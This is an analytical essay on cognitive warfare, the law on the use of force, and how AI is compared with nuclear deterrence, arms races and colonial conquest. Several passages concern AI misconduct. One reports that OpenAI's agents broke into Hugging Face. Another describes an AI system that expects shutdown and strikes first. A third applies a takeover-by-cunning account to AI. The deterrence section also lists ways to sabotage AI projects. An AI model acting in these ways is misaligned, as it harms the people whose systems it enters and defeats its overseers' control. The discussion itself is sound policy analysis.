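Another criticism comes from strategic studies and the science of emotion. In the tradition of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*, a conflict becomes war only when both sides use violence or are ready to. Critics in this tradition say that writers on cognitive warfare also confuse categories by treating the mind as a weapon, a target and a battlefield at once. An attacker can't move around inside a mind as an army moves across a battlefield, and can only try to influence it from outside.

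These critics would call the activity attempted subversion, an effort to create or deepen conflicts within a society, and would name the emotion it relies on. Fear makes people seek safety, anger makes them blame someone and take risks, and hatred makes violence between groups more likely. An analyst who recognises an attempt at anger-based subversion can predict roughly what people will do if it works, and surveys can track whether they are getting angrier. The concept of cognitive warfare includes no comparable explanation of how changed thoughts lead to action.

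The persuasion experiments support the complaint about action, since the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the best at getting people to act. They give less support to the emphasis on emotion, because filling a conversation with facts changed policy attitudes more than most other techniques did. Emotion may matter more for getting people to act on a grievance they already have, as players in the RAND games assumed.

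Supporters of the emotional account suggest that governments should dampen the emotions that divide their societies and cultivate those that unite them, such as national pride. But a government that manages its citizens' feelings for security reasons could harm democracy as much as one that declares a war for their minds.

### Sabotage, espionage and subversion

Thomas Rid, a political scientist, made a similar argument about hacking in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, a 2012 article that became a book. Drawing on Clausewitz, he argued that an act of war must be potentially lethal, be a means of imposing one's will, and serve a political purpose that the attacker eventually makes known. Rid found no cyberattack that met all three conditions. He classified the politically motivated ones as sabotage, which damages systems, as Stuxnet did; espionage, which steals information; or subversion,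 which undermines an established authority. He added that computers often let states do these things with less violence, because code can damage centrifuges that might otherwise have to be bombed.

John Stone replied in *Cyber War Will Take Place!* (2013) that war requires force, but the force need not kill anyone. An air raid that destroyed an empty factory would still be an act of war. A cyberattack that wrecked the same factory would have the same effect, so in his view it could be an act of war too.

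In 2025 a London hospital trust said that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing supplier the year before had contributed to a patient's death. But the attackers wanted money, so the attack doesn't meet Rid's condition that war be political.

Rid's categories of sabotage, espionage and subversion fit the campaigns that AI companies have reported. The thefts from Ukrainian drone makers were espionage, and the fake Malaysian voters were attempted subversion. He also thought that the internet made subversive movements easier to start and harder to hold together, which matches the declining success of street protests since 2010. But his categories don't cover economic control, such as when one country stops selling rare earths to another.

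### What the law counts as force

International law distinguishes the use of force from an armed attack, and this distinction matters more to governments than any theorist's definition of war. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force between states, while Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, although the US government has long argued that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence.

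The Charter's history and wording suggest that "force" means armed force. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, Brazil proposed adding economic pressure to the ban, and the other delegations voted it down. Article 41 lists breaking off economic relations and cutting communications among the measures "not involving the use of armed force". In the Nicaragua case, the court found that arming and training rebels was a use of force, but that funding them was only unlawful intervention. It did not find that the American trade embargo violated even the rule against intervention.

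Intervention is unlawful when it coerces a state over something it has the right to decide for itself, such as its form of government. Propaganda usually doesn't break this rule, because its audience can ignore it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which a group of legal experts applied existing law to cyber operations, counts an operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of physical force. A psychological operation that only undermines confidence in a government does not meet that test.

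| Act against another state | Usual legal view | Replies open to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | Not force, and usually not unlawful intervention | Exposing it, expelling diplomats, its own sanctions |
| Refusing to sell goods or AI services | Not force, and lawful unless a treaty forbids it | Its own trade measures, legal claims |
| Hacking an election to change the count | Unlawful intervention | All of the above, and countermeasures |
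| Hacking that kills people or wrecks machinery | Use of force, and an armed attack if grave enough | All of the above, and military self-defence if it is an armed attack |
| Blockading ports with warships | Use of force, and usually an armed attack | The same |

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal, such as breaking a treaty obligation or disrupting a server abroad. A state may legally take one to make an offender stop, as long as it is proportionate and involves no force. The table simplifies a disputed subject. France and the Netherlands, for example, have said that a cyber operation with extremely serious economic effects might count as force even if it caused no physical damage.

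Whether an act counts as a use of force depends on how it causes harm, so the law treats an embargo differently from a blockade even though both can cause the same hunger. Applied to AI services, this rule would produce equally odd results. If a supplier cut off foreign hospitals that depended on its system, patients might die, yet the supplier's government would probably not have used force. If the same government sent those hospitals a corrupted update that gave wrong doses, it probably would have. A state that stayed on the lawful side of this line could gain a great deal of control before its target had any right to respond with force. But the rule also protects countries from governments that would use a hostile television station as a reason for invasion.

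Calling something war does not change how the law classifies it, as the insurance dispute over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack showed. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for its losses. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "warlike" acts and Western governments had blamed the Russian military. Courts in New Jersey ruled for Merck because it had no reason to expect the exclusion to cover anything except traditional warfare.

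### What the word changes

The best reason for using the word "war" is that it gets attention. NATO's scientists began most of their projects on cognitive warfare after the alliance's research board named it a strategic challenge in 2022. Funding is less certain. The Irregular Warfare Initiative notes that Congress cut the US military's budget for information operations by 74% between 2009 and 2015, while American soldiers were still fighting in Afghanistan. Members of Congress couldn't see what the programmes achieved, and the public disliked them. In a 2002 poll, 74% of Americans disapproved of their government spreading false stories, while in another poll only 24% disapproved of attacks on terrorists that were likely to kill civilians. The questions were very different, but the results suggest that most Americans disapproved of official lying even during the war on terror.

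Calling it war also helps determine who responds. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military cyber and intelligence agencies to defend American election infrastructure (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon directs cyber, intelligence agencies to counter foreign election threats*). Military units have skills that county election offices lack and can act against hackers abroad, but they are much less suited to deciding which political claims Americans should believe. *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* accepts this and proposes that civilian institutions protect opinion at home while the alliance acts against opponents abroad. Even Krewson calls the term "warfare" "somewhat misleading", because armed forces can't solve the problem alone.

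The idea of an enemy fits conflict between states best, and in other contests it can lead people to blame the wrong group. A faction that wants to take over its own country could use a declared war for citizens' minds to justify emergency powers and make opponents look like foreign agents. In gradual disempowerment there may be no enemy at all, only firms and ministries that each have good reasons to use AI that outperforms people. A country that looked for an attacker would miss this process or wrongly blame foreigners for it.

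Victory is just as hard to define. A war usually ends when one side accepts terms or can't continue, but a contest over opinion has no end point. After Russian agents poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former spy, in England in 2018, Britain published intelligence on those responsible, and almost 30 countries expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats and intelligence officers. *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* treats this as a success, and by the standards of diplomacy it was. It also acknowledges that such disclosures did not stop Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. If success means that opponents no longer influence anyone, no open society will achieve it, and a government that promised it would always have an excuse to control what people read. A defender could instead aim to keep elections, courts and newspapers able to correct mistakes after a campaign has fooled people.

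## Comparisons with nuclear weapons, arms races and conquest

Writers also compare AI with nuclear weapons, arms races and colonial conquest. All three involve physical force or the threat of it, so they only partly fit domination without force. The comparisons matter because each one leads people to favour a particular policy. Someone who thinks of AI as a bomb will look to treaties and deterrence, while someone who thinks of it as a race will want to develop it faster.

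### A weapon against trust

Harari called AI "a social weapon of mass destruction" in a conversation with Ian Bremmer. According to GZERO Media's *AI is a “social weapon of mass destruction” to humanity* (2024), he meant that AI can imitate intimacy, and that this could destroy people's trust in each other and their ability to hold a conversation, both of which democracy needs. The comparison is about how widely the damage would spread. Harari thinks AI frightens dictators as well as democratic leaders.

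A nuclear explosion happens at a known time and place and harms people whether or not they cooperate, whereas trust declines over years for many reasons, and a chatbot can damage it only if people talk to the chatbot. Another difference, which Harari pointed out in an essay for The Economist, is that nuclear weapons can't invent more powerful nuclear weapons, but AI can help make more powerful AI. He proposed safety checks before release, as for new medicines, and a rule that AI must disclose that it is AI. Neither proposal comes from nuclear policy or depends on the comparison with nuclear weapons, and the experiments on labelling give little reason to expect much from the disclosure rule.

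In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, objects that this encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. It suggests a better comparison is nuclear winter, the global cold and crop failures that smoke from burning cities might cause. Those effects would spread through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict, as distrust and polarisation might. Nuclear winter is closer to gradual disempowerment than an explosion is, but it would still have a clear starting date, which gradual disempowerment may not.

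### Deterrence by sabotage

The most detailed nuclear comparison concerns how states might behave rather than what AI does to its victims. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, start from mutual assured destruction. Two nuclear powers leave each other alone because each could still destroy the other after being hit first. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect a similar standoff over superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Their argument goes like this:

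1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of it could endanger them all.
2. Rivals will therefore treat an attempt to build it first as a threat to their survival.
3. AI projects are easy to sabotage, so rivals will be able to stop the attempt.

Conclusion: states that understand this will not try for a monopoly.

For the third premise, Hendrycks and colleagues list ways to sabotage an AI project, including bribing or blackmailing insiders, hacking in to corrupt training data, and attacking cooling or power. Training a large model is unpredictable even without interference, so its owners might mistake sabotage for a bug. Burying a data centre would protect it from missiles, but building it would take three to five times as long, and the whole project might cost several hundred billion dollars.

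Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses that starts with spying and continues through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. A state could take the first few steps without physical force, so a contest over world domination might be fought for a while entirely through computer networks. But the lower steps deter partly because a state could escalate to the higher ones. The feared monopoly on power is also mainly military, since they imagine superintelligence producing sensors that find hidden nuclear submarines or a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure.

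"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes several policies modelled on nuclear practice. States would make the escalation ladder clear to each other, as nuclear rivals did. They would build large data centres far from cities, as superpowers did with missile silos. They would agree not to fortify AI projects, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences, and would let other states inspect the projects. They would also track AI chips as they track enriched uranium, to keep the chips from terrorists.

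### Objections to the sabotage comparison

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can tell when a nuclear attack has happened, whereas AI progress has no such clear moment. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that a state would struggle to see how close its rival was to superintelligence. David Abecassis thought that AI might go from doing its own research to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. His *Refining MAIM* (2025) was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence.

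Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that vague threats can deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, and nobody has taken the grid down to test the limit. They also say that MAIM needs no proof of who carried out an attack, because it works by stopping a project, not punishing one. They expect the dangerous phase to last months or years, and name fully automated AI research as the activity to deter.

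Hendrycks and Khoja's point about proof answers only half of the objection. An anonymous attack can delay a project, but they also want early attacks to warn the rival to stop. The secrecy that protects the attacker defeats that purpose if the rival's government blames a failed training run on a bug.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a different problem, which is that giving up a project costs about as much as losing it to sabotage. Suppose that a project has a chance *p* of surviving attack, that success is worth *V*, and that an attack costs the owner *C* on top of the lost project. Compared with stopping voluntarily, the expected gain from continuing is:

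*pV* − (1 − *p*)*C*

This is positive whenever *p* is greater than *C* / (*V* + *C*). If the state would lose only the project to sabotage, *C* is zero and the project is worth continuing at any chance of success. If *C* equals *V*, the state needs a better than even chance. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that defending the project would be expensive, which lowers the gain, and that a state that continued despite repeated attacks would face harsher ones. Harsher attacks raise *C*, and making *C* large would probably take missiles.

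Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar result from the defender's side in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that if AI projects became hard to hack, deterrence would depend entirely on missiles and be dangerously unstable. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, but they note that the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

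Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is one of the few to put numbers on MAIM. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives his estimates for the case in which the United States leads. Delaney sees a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. The same numbers imply a 17% chance that China would attack and the United States would not back down, which is the most dangerous outcome. These are one person's guesses, but they show that someone who takes MAIM seriously can think a standoff is unlikely and a disastrous attempt at one fairly plausible.

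An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the logic of nuclear deterrence breaks down completely with AGI. Nuclear rivals gained nothing by striking first, but the first state to build AGI might win everything. Because all states would share the risk of extinction but only the winner would benefit, each might launch an unsafe system to stop a rival from launching first. The essay calls this the "suicide region". Its conclusion depends on the winner's advantage being real and lasting, which is also the doubtful step in the argument that one country could outgrow the rest.

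Others draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient to attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats. Both lessons have a basis in history, since the superpowers protected their missiles in submarines and hardened silos but left most of their cities undefended. The two sides disagree about whether a data centre is more like a missile or a city, and nuclear history can't settle that.

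### Lessons from nuclear control

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI. They cover the early years of a powerful technology, international security, treaties and agencies, and domestic safety rules. A common justification for the comparison is that both technologies have civilian and military uses, came from scientific breakthroughs and could cause enormous harm. The works also acknowledge that software is harder to find and count than uranium, that private companies lead in AI, that AI changes much faster, and that governments disagree about AI's dangers, whereas few doubted the bomb's dangers after Hiroshima.

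Hatz thinks the comparison is useful despite these differences. It provides a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, makes it possible to discuss radical proposals, and shows what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent and rejected it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed only after each superpower could destroy the other. On this reading, a plan that freezes one country's lead in AI will look unfair to everyone else and will probably fail.

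This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it makes the comparison almost impossible to refute, since both similarities and differences count as lessons. The review's method also favours a positive verdict, because Hatz included works that draw recommendations for AI from the nuclear case. This mostly excluded writers who reject the comparison without drawing recommendations from it.

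The proposal to control AI chips as governments control uranium suits some dangers better than others. It makes some sense for the largest models, which need huge numbers of chips, although some of its supporters admit that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that nuclear technology has no equivalent to publishing a trained model for anyone to copy. It makes much less sense for persuasion, because small, cheap models can persuade about as well as much larger ones, so a government could track every chip in the world's biggest data centres and still miss an influence operation.

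### Weak controls on information technology

Dumbacher classifies AI as an information technology and expects governments to control it less strictly than nuclear weapons. She notes that strategists also compared earlier non-kinetic technologies with nuclear weapons, and that scholars found those comparisons misleading. She lists what governments have agreed about each kind of technology.

| Technology | Dumbacher's class | International controls she lists |
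|---|---|---|
| Internet | Non-kinetic | UN expert reports, confidence-building measures |
| Radio spectrum | Non-kinetic | Rules coordinated by the International Telecommunication Union |
| Automation | Non-kinetic | None |
| Aircraft | Kinetic | Chicago Convention, an aviation agency |
| Chemical weapons | Kinetic | Treaties and an inspection body |
| Biological weapons | Kinetic | Treaties with limited enforcement |
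| Nuclear fission | Kinetic | Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections, arms treaties between pairs of states |
| Autonomous weapons | Kinetic | A political declaration |

Dumbacher concludes that cooperative arrangements for non-kinetic technologies have at best been informal. Leaders feel less urgency when harm is intangible and the technology has many ordinary uses, especially if a treaty would mean giving up an advantage. She thinks the same is likely to be true of AGI.

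The pattern is real, but she overstates it. The radio regulations and the 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime are binding treaties, while autonomous weapons, which she classes as kinetic, are covered only by a declaration. Governments may accept binding rules when they can check them or need them for their own purposes, which would explain the table better. Two countries that broadcast on the same frequency both lose, but a country that gives up covert propaganda loses a tool its rivals may keep. If so, a treaty against AI influence campaigns is unlikely, and rules on things that inspectors can see have better prospects.

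The political scientist James Fearon challenges the comparison in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers. He argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise nuclear weapons, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. In that case, a country with a modest nuclear arsenal could refuse to obey a rival with far better AI, as Winter-Levy said of Russia and North Korea. Rendall and colleagues reply that people may be as badly placed to judge this as gorillas would be to predict how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence, but it gives no reason to think that the countermeasures would fail.

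### The arms race

American politicians compare AI development to a race more than to anything else. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and in September 2026 Rendall and colleagues quoted the president as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, has warned that a country that falls behind in AI will fall behind everywhere. As in the Cold War, two powers fear falling behind each other, and each treats the other's investment as a reason to invest more.

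In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object that this race has no finish line. The space race ended for most people when astronauts walked on the Moon, but a country that leads in AI has to keep leading. Knowledge also spreads to rivals, so a leader that moves faster can speed them up too. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, and DeepSeek had a rival model four months later, partly because OpenAI had shown that the approach was possible. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but those leads depend on factories and manufacturing skill that nobody can copy from a research paper.

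The finish-line objection counts against a running race more than an arms race. Britain and Germany competed to build battleships before 1914 with no finish line either. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described such competition with a pair of equations, in which *x* and *y* are two countries' spending on arms:

d*x*/d*t* = *ay* − *mx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *bx* − *ny* + *h*

Here *a* and *b* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other, *m* and *n* measure how much the cost of its own arms holds it back, and *g* and *h* stand for lasting grievances. If *mn* is greater than *ab*, spending levels off. Otherwise it keeps rising until something outside the model, such as war or bankruptcy, stops it, and the model doesn't define a winner in either case.

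AI fits the arms race model badly because so much of the spending is commercial. An American company that builds a data centre may be reacting to China, to another American company or to its own customers. James Lewis, who writes for the Washington think tank CEPA, makes this point and adds that AI is not a weapon. Earlier rivals could count battleships or missiles, but AI has so many measures that people can choose the ones that support their view. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, classes AI with electricity and telecommunications as a technology that can raise output across the whole economy, and one country's use of electricity did not make another's less useful.

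Hatz reports that scholars mostly accept this objection to calling all of AI competition an arms race, but many still see one in military uses. Ukraine and Russia already use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission, and each side has to respond to the other's improvements. The same could happen with hacking tools, though less visibly. Defenders of the comparison can also argue that if AI starts to improve itself, a lead of a few months could become permanent, which would give the race a finish line. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because returns to research usually diminish and rivals would soon start the same process. The arms race comparison can't resolve this disagreement about how AI research will progress.

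Describing AI development as a race usually leads to lighter regulation. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and avoid European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal paper, describes how the race framing limits regulation at home and reduces international efforts to nonbinding statements of principle. Arbel and Tokson worry most about safety, because companies in a hurry test less. Hatz describes a model that combines an arms race with a patent race, in which closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. In that model, better safety can raise the risk if it tempts developers to deploy less mature systems.

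The story of an arms race could also become self-fulfilling if each country sees the other's preparations as hostile. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so American talk of a race might start one. They list three dangers for the United States: a rival could overtake it, the contest could lead to war, and everyone could lose control of the technology. Only the last of these dangers is new. Lewis strongly dislikes the word "race" but accepts that the competition is real, while other critics sometimes write as if dropping the word would end the rivalry.

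For countries other than the United States and China, the metaphor suggests that their main decision is which side to join. The Bennett School essay calls this harmful. It argues that these countries need to know which parts of their AI supply they couldn't replace, and should use public purchasing and competition law to reduce those weaknesses. This advice addresses economic control, because a country that depends on a single supplier can be cut off whether or not that supplier is winning.

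Some writers compare AI competition to a sport other than a race. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that success depends on how much benefit remains after accidents, misuse and disruption. The pentathlon comparison treats caution as part of competing. But it still presents AI as a contest to be won, and it is even harder to tell who is winning across five events than in one.

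### Data as a colony's raw material

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who study media and communication, developed the idea of "data colonialism" in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). They argue that companies treat the record of people's lives as a free resource, the way European colonists treated land and labour. Technology companies take data and sell back services, just as colonial powers took raw materials cheaply and sold back finished goods. They also compare terms of service with the *Requerimiento*, a declaration demanding submission to the Crown, which Spanish conquerors read aloud in Spanish to people who could not understand it.

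At Davos in 2020, Harari asked whether a country would still be independent if someone in San Francisco or Beijing knew the personal history of every politician, judge and journalist in it. He said that a foreign power with enough data would not need to send soldiers to control a country.

Colonial conquest differs most obviously from data collection in its violence. The *Requerimiento* threatened people who refused with war and enslavement, while someone who rejects terms of service loses an account. Taking land also deprives its previous owner of it, whereas copying data does not deprive the person it describes. Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing what colonialism did, which was to take resources and reorganise life around the taking, without claiming that the methods are the same. This makes the comparison consistent but weakens it as an argument about control, because those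 methods stopped colonised people from refusing.

Critics on the left add that the phrase blurs inequalities, such as the one between a person scrolling through a feed in London and a worker in Nairobi who labels violent images for a few dollars a day. Michael Kwet prefers the term "digital colonialism", which he applies to American companies' ownership of the software, cloud services and networks that poorer countries use. This version is closer to the chokepoints that governments and companies have used.

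The policies that follow include domestic data storage, local AI models and community ownership. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition for the Māori language and kept control of the recordings behind it. In 2016 India's telecoms regulator blocked Free Basics, a Facebook service that gave people free access to a limited set of websites. Facebook had campaigned hard for the service but had to withdraw it. A colony could not have refused in this way, but India is large and lost little by refusing. A small country whose hospitals already ran on a foreign company's AI might lose a great deal.

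### Conquerors and foreign powers

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, its rivals could be as helpless as the Aztecs were against the Conquistadors. The comparison is meant to show what a gap in technology can do, but the conquest was much less one-sided than it implies. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with several hundred soldiers, and the Aztecs drove him out of their capital the next year with heavy losses. He took the city in 1521, after smallpox had killed a great many of its people, with the help of tens of thousands of indigenous allies who wanted to end Aztec rule.

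Kokotajlo used the same history more carefully in a 2020 essay on Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander who seized ports such as Goa and Malacca. He argued that a small group can take over a region with a modest lead in technology if it is also better at diplomacy and deceit. Albuquerque matters to the argument because European diseases did not weaken his opponents. On this account, the lesson for AI is that an attacker would look for the target's existing enemies and offer to help them, as the East India Company did. All three conquerors still fought, and Cortés's allies did much of his fighting. These cases support the claim that cunning can make a small force more effective, but in none of them did cunning replace force altogether.

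Other writers picture AI itself as the foreign power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Hendrycks and Khoja adapted the phrase to describe military geniuses. Harari told the Davos meeting in 2026 to expect millions of AI immigrants who would need no visas, and asked whether governments would recognise them as legal persons. A government would want to know whom a large group of skilled immigrants obeyed, and it should probably ask the same about AI systems in its ministries.

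Theories of war can also apply to machines. Rendall and colleagues describe how people might fear that an AI system would soon gain the upper hand, while the system expected them to shut it down. Each side might then have a reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate. States have faced this problem for centuries, and treaties, inspections and gradual concessions have sometimes eased it.

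Unlike a foreign state, AI has no territory or population of its own. It runs on computers that companies own, in buildings that police can enter. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, both companies were American and no government had ordered the attack. Comparing AI to a foreign state could lead people to overlook the owners, who can be held responsible today, and can make a company's product sound like an independent nation with rights. Writers who use the comparison could reply that ownership will mean little if the owners can no longer control their systems. That is a reason to keep the comparison for a danger that may come later, and to ask now which company or government a given system serves.

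### Whether metaphors change minds

All these disputes assume that the choice of comparison affects what people want done. Psychologists have tested this on other subjects. In a 2011 study, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people one of two reports about crime in an invented city. One version called crime a beast and the other called it a virus, but they were otherwise identical. About 71% of those who read the beast version wanted stronger policing, compared with 54% of those who read the virus version. Few thought the metaphor had influenced them. Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014, adding a version without a metaphor, and found no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky later found the effect again with revised questions, so it seems to be fragile and to depend on how researchers measure it.

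Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) compared the metaphors of "war" and "race" for climate change. Americans who read about a war against climate change felt more urgency, and were more willing to change their behaviour, than those who read about a race. It would be risky to assume the same holds for AI, because a war or race over AI is against a foreign country, while one against climate change is not.

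Most research on AI metaphors has been about single products. In a 2020 study, Pranav Khadpe and colleagues described the same chatbot to different users with different metaphors, such as a toddler or a trained professional. Users were more satisfied with the chatbot when the metaphor led them to expect less of it. This is evidence that metaphors affect how people treat AI, but the study did not measure support for policies.

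In a survey of 2,000 Americans published in 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly showed people a message about national competition, the risk of war, humanity's common interests, or none of these. They then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an AI arms race. On average people weakly agreed with both, and the messages made at most a modest difference. The study can't isolate the effect of the phrase "arms race", because the messages contained arguments as well as imagery and the cooperation question used the phrase for everyone.

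A direct test would give everyone the same facts about American and Chinese AI, describe the situation to some as a race, to others as a war and to others as competition, and then ask about safety rules, military spending and treaties. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind for "race" or "war", so Arbel and Tokson's claim that most readers of the word "race" assume a finish line is a plausible guess. Even a good experiment would leave out the people with the most influence over policy, such as senators and ministers. Those who talk about a race may have chosen the word to support policies they already wanted, in which case a better metaphor would have less effect on their votes than on their speeches.
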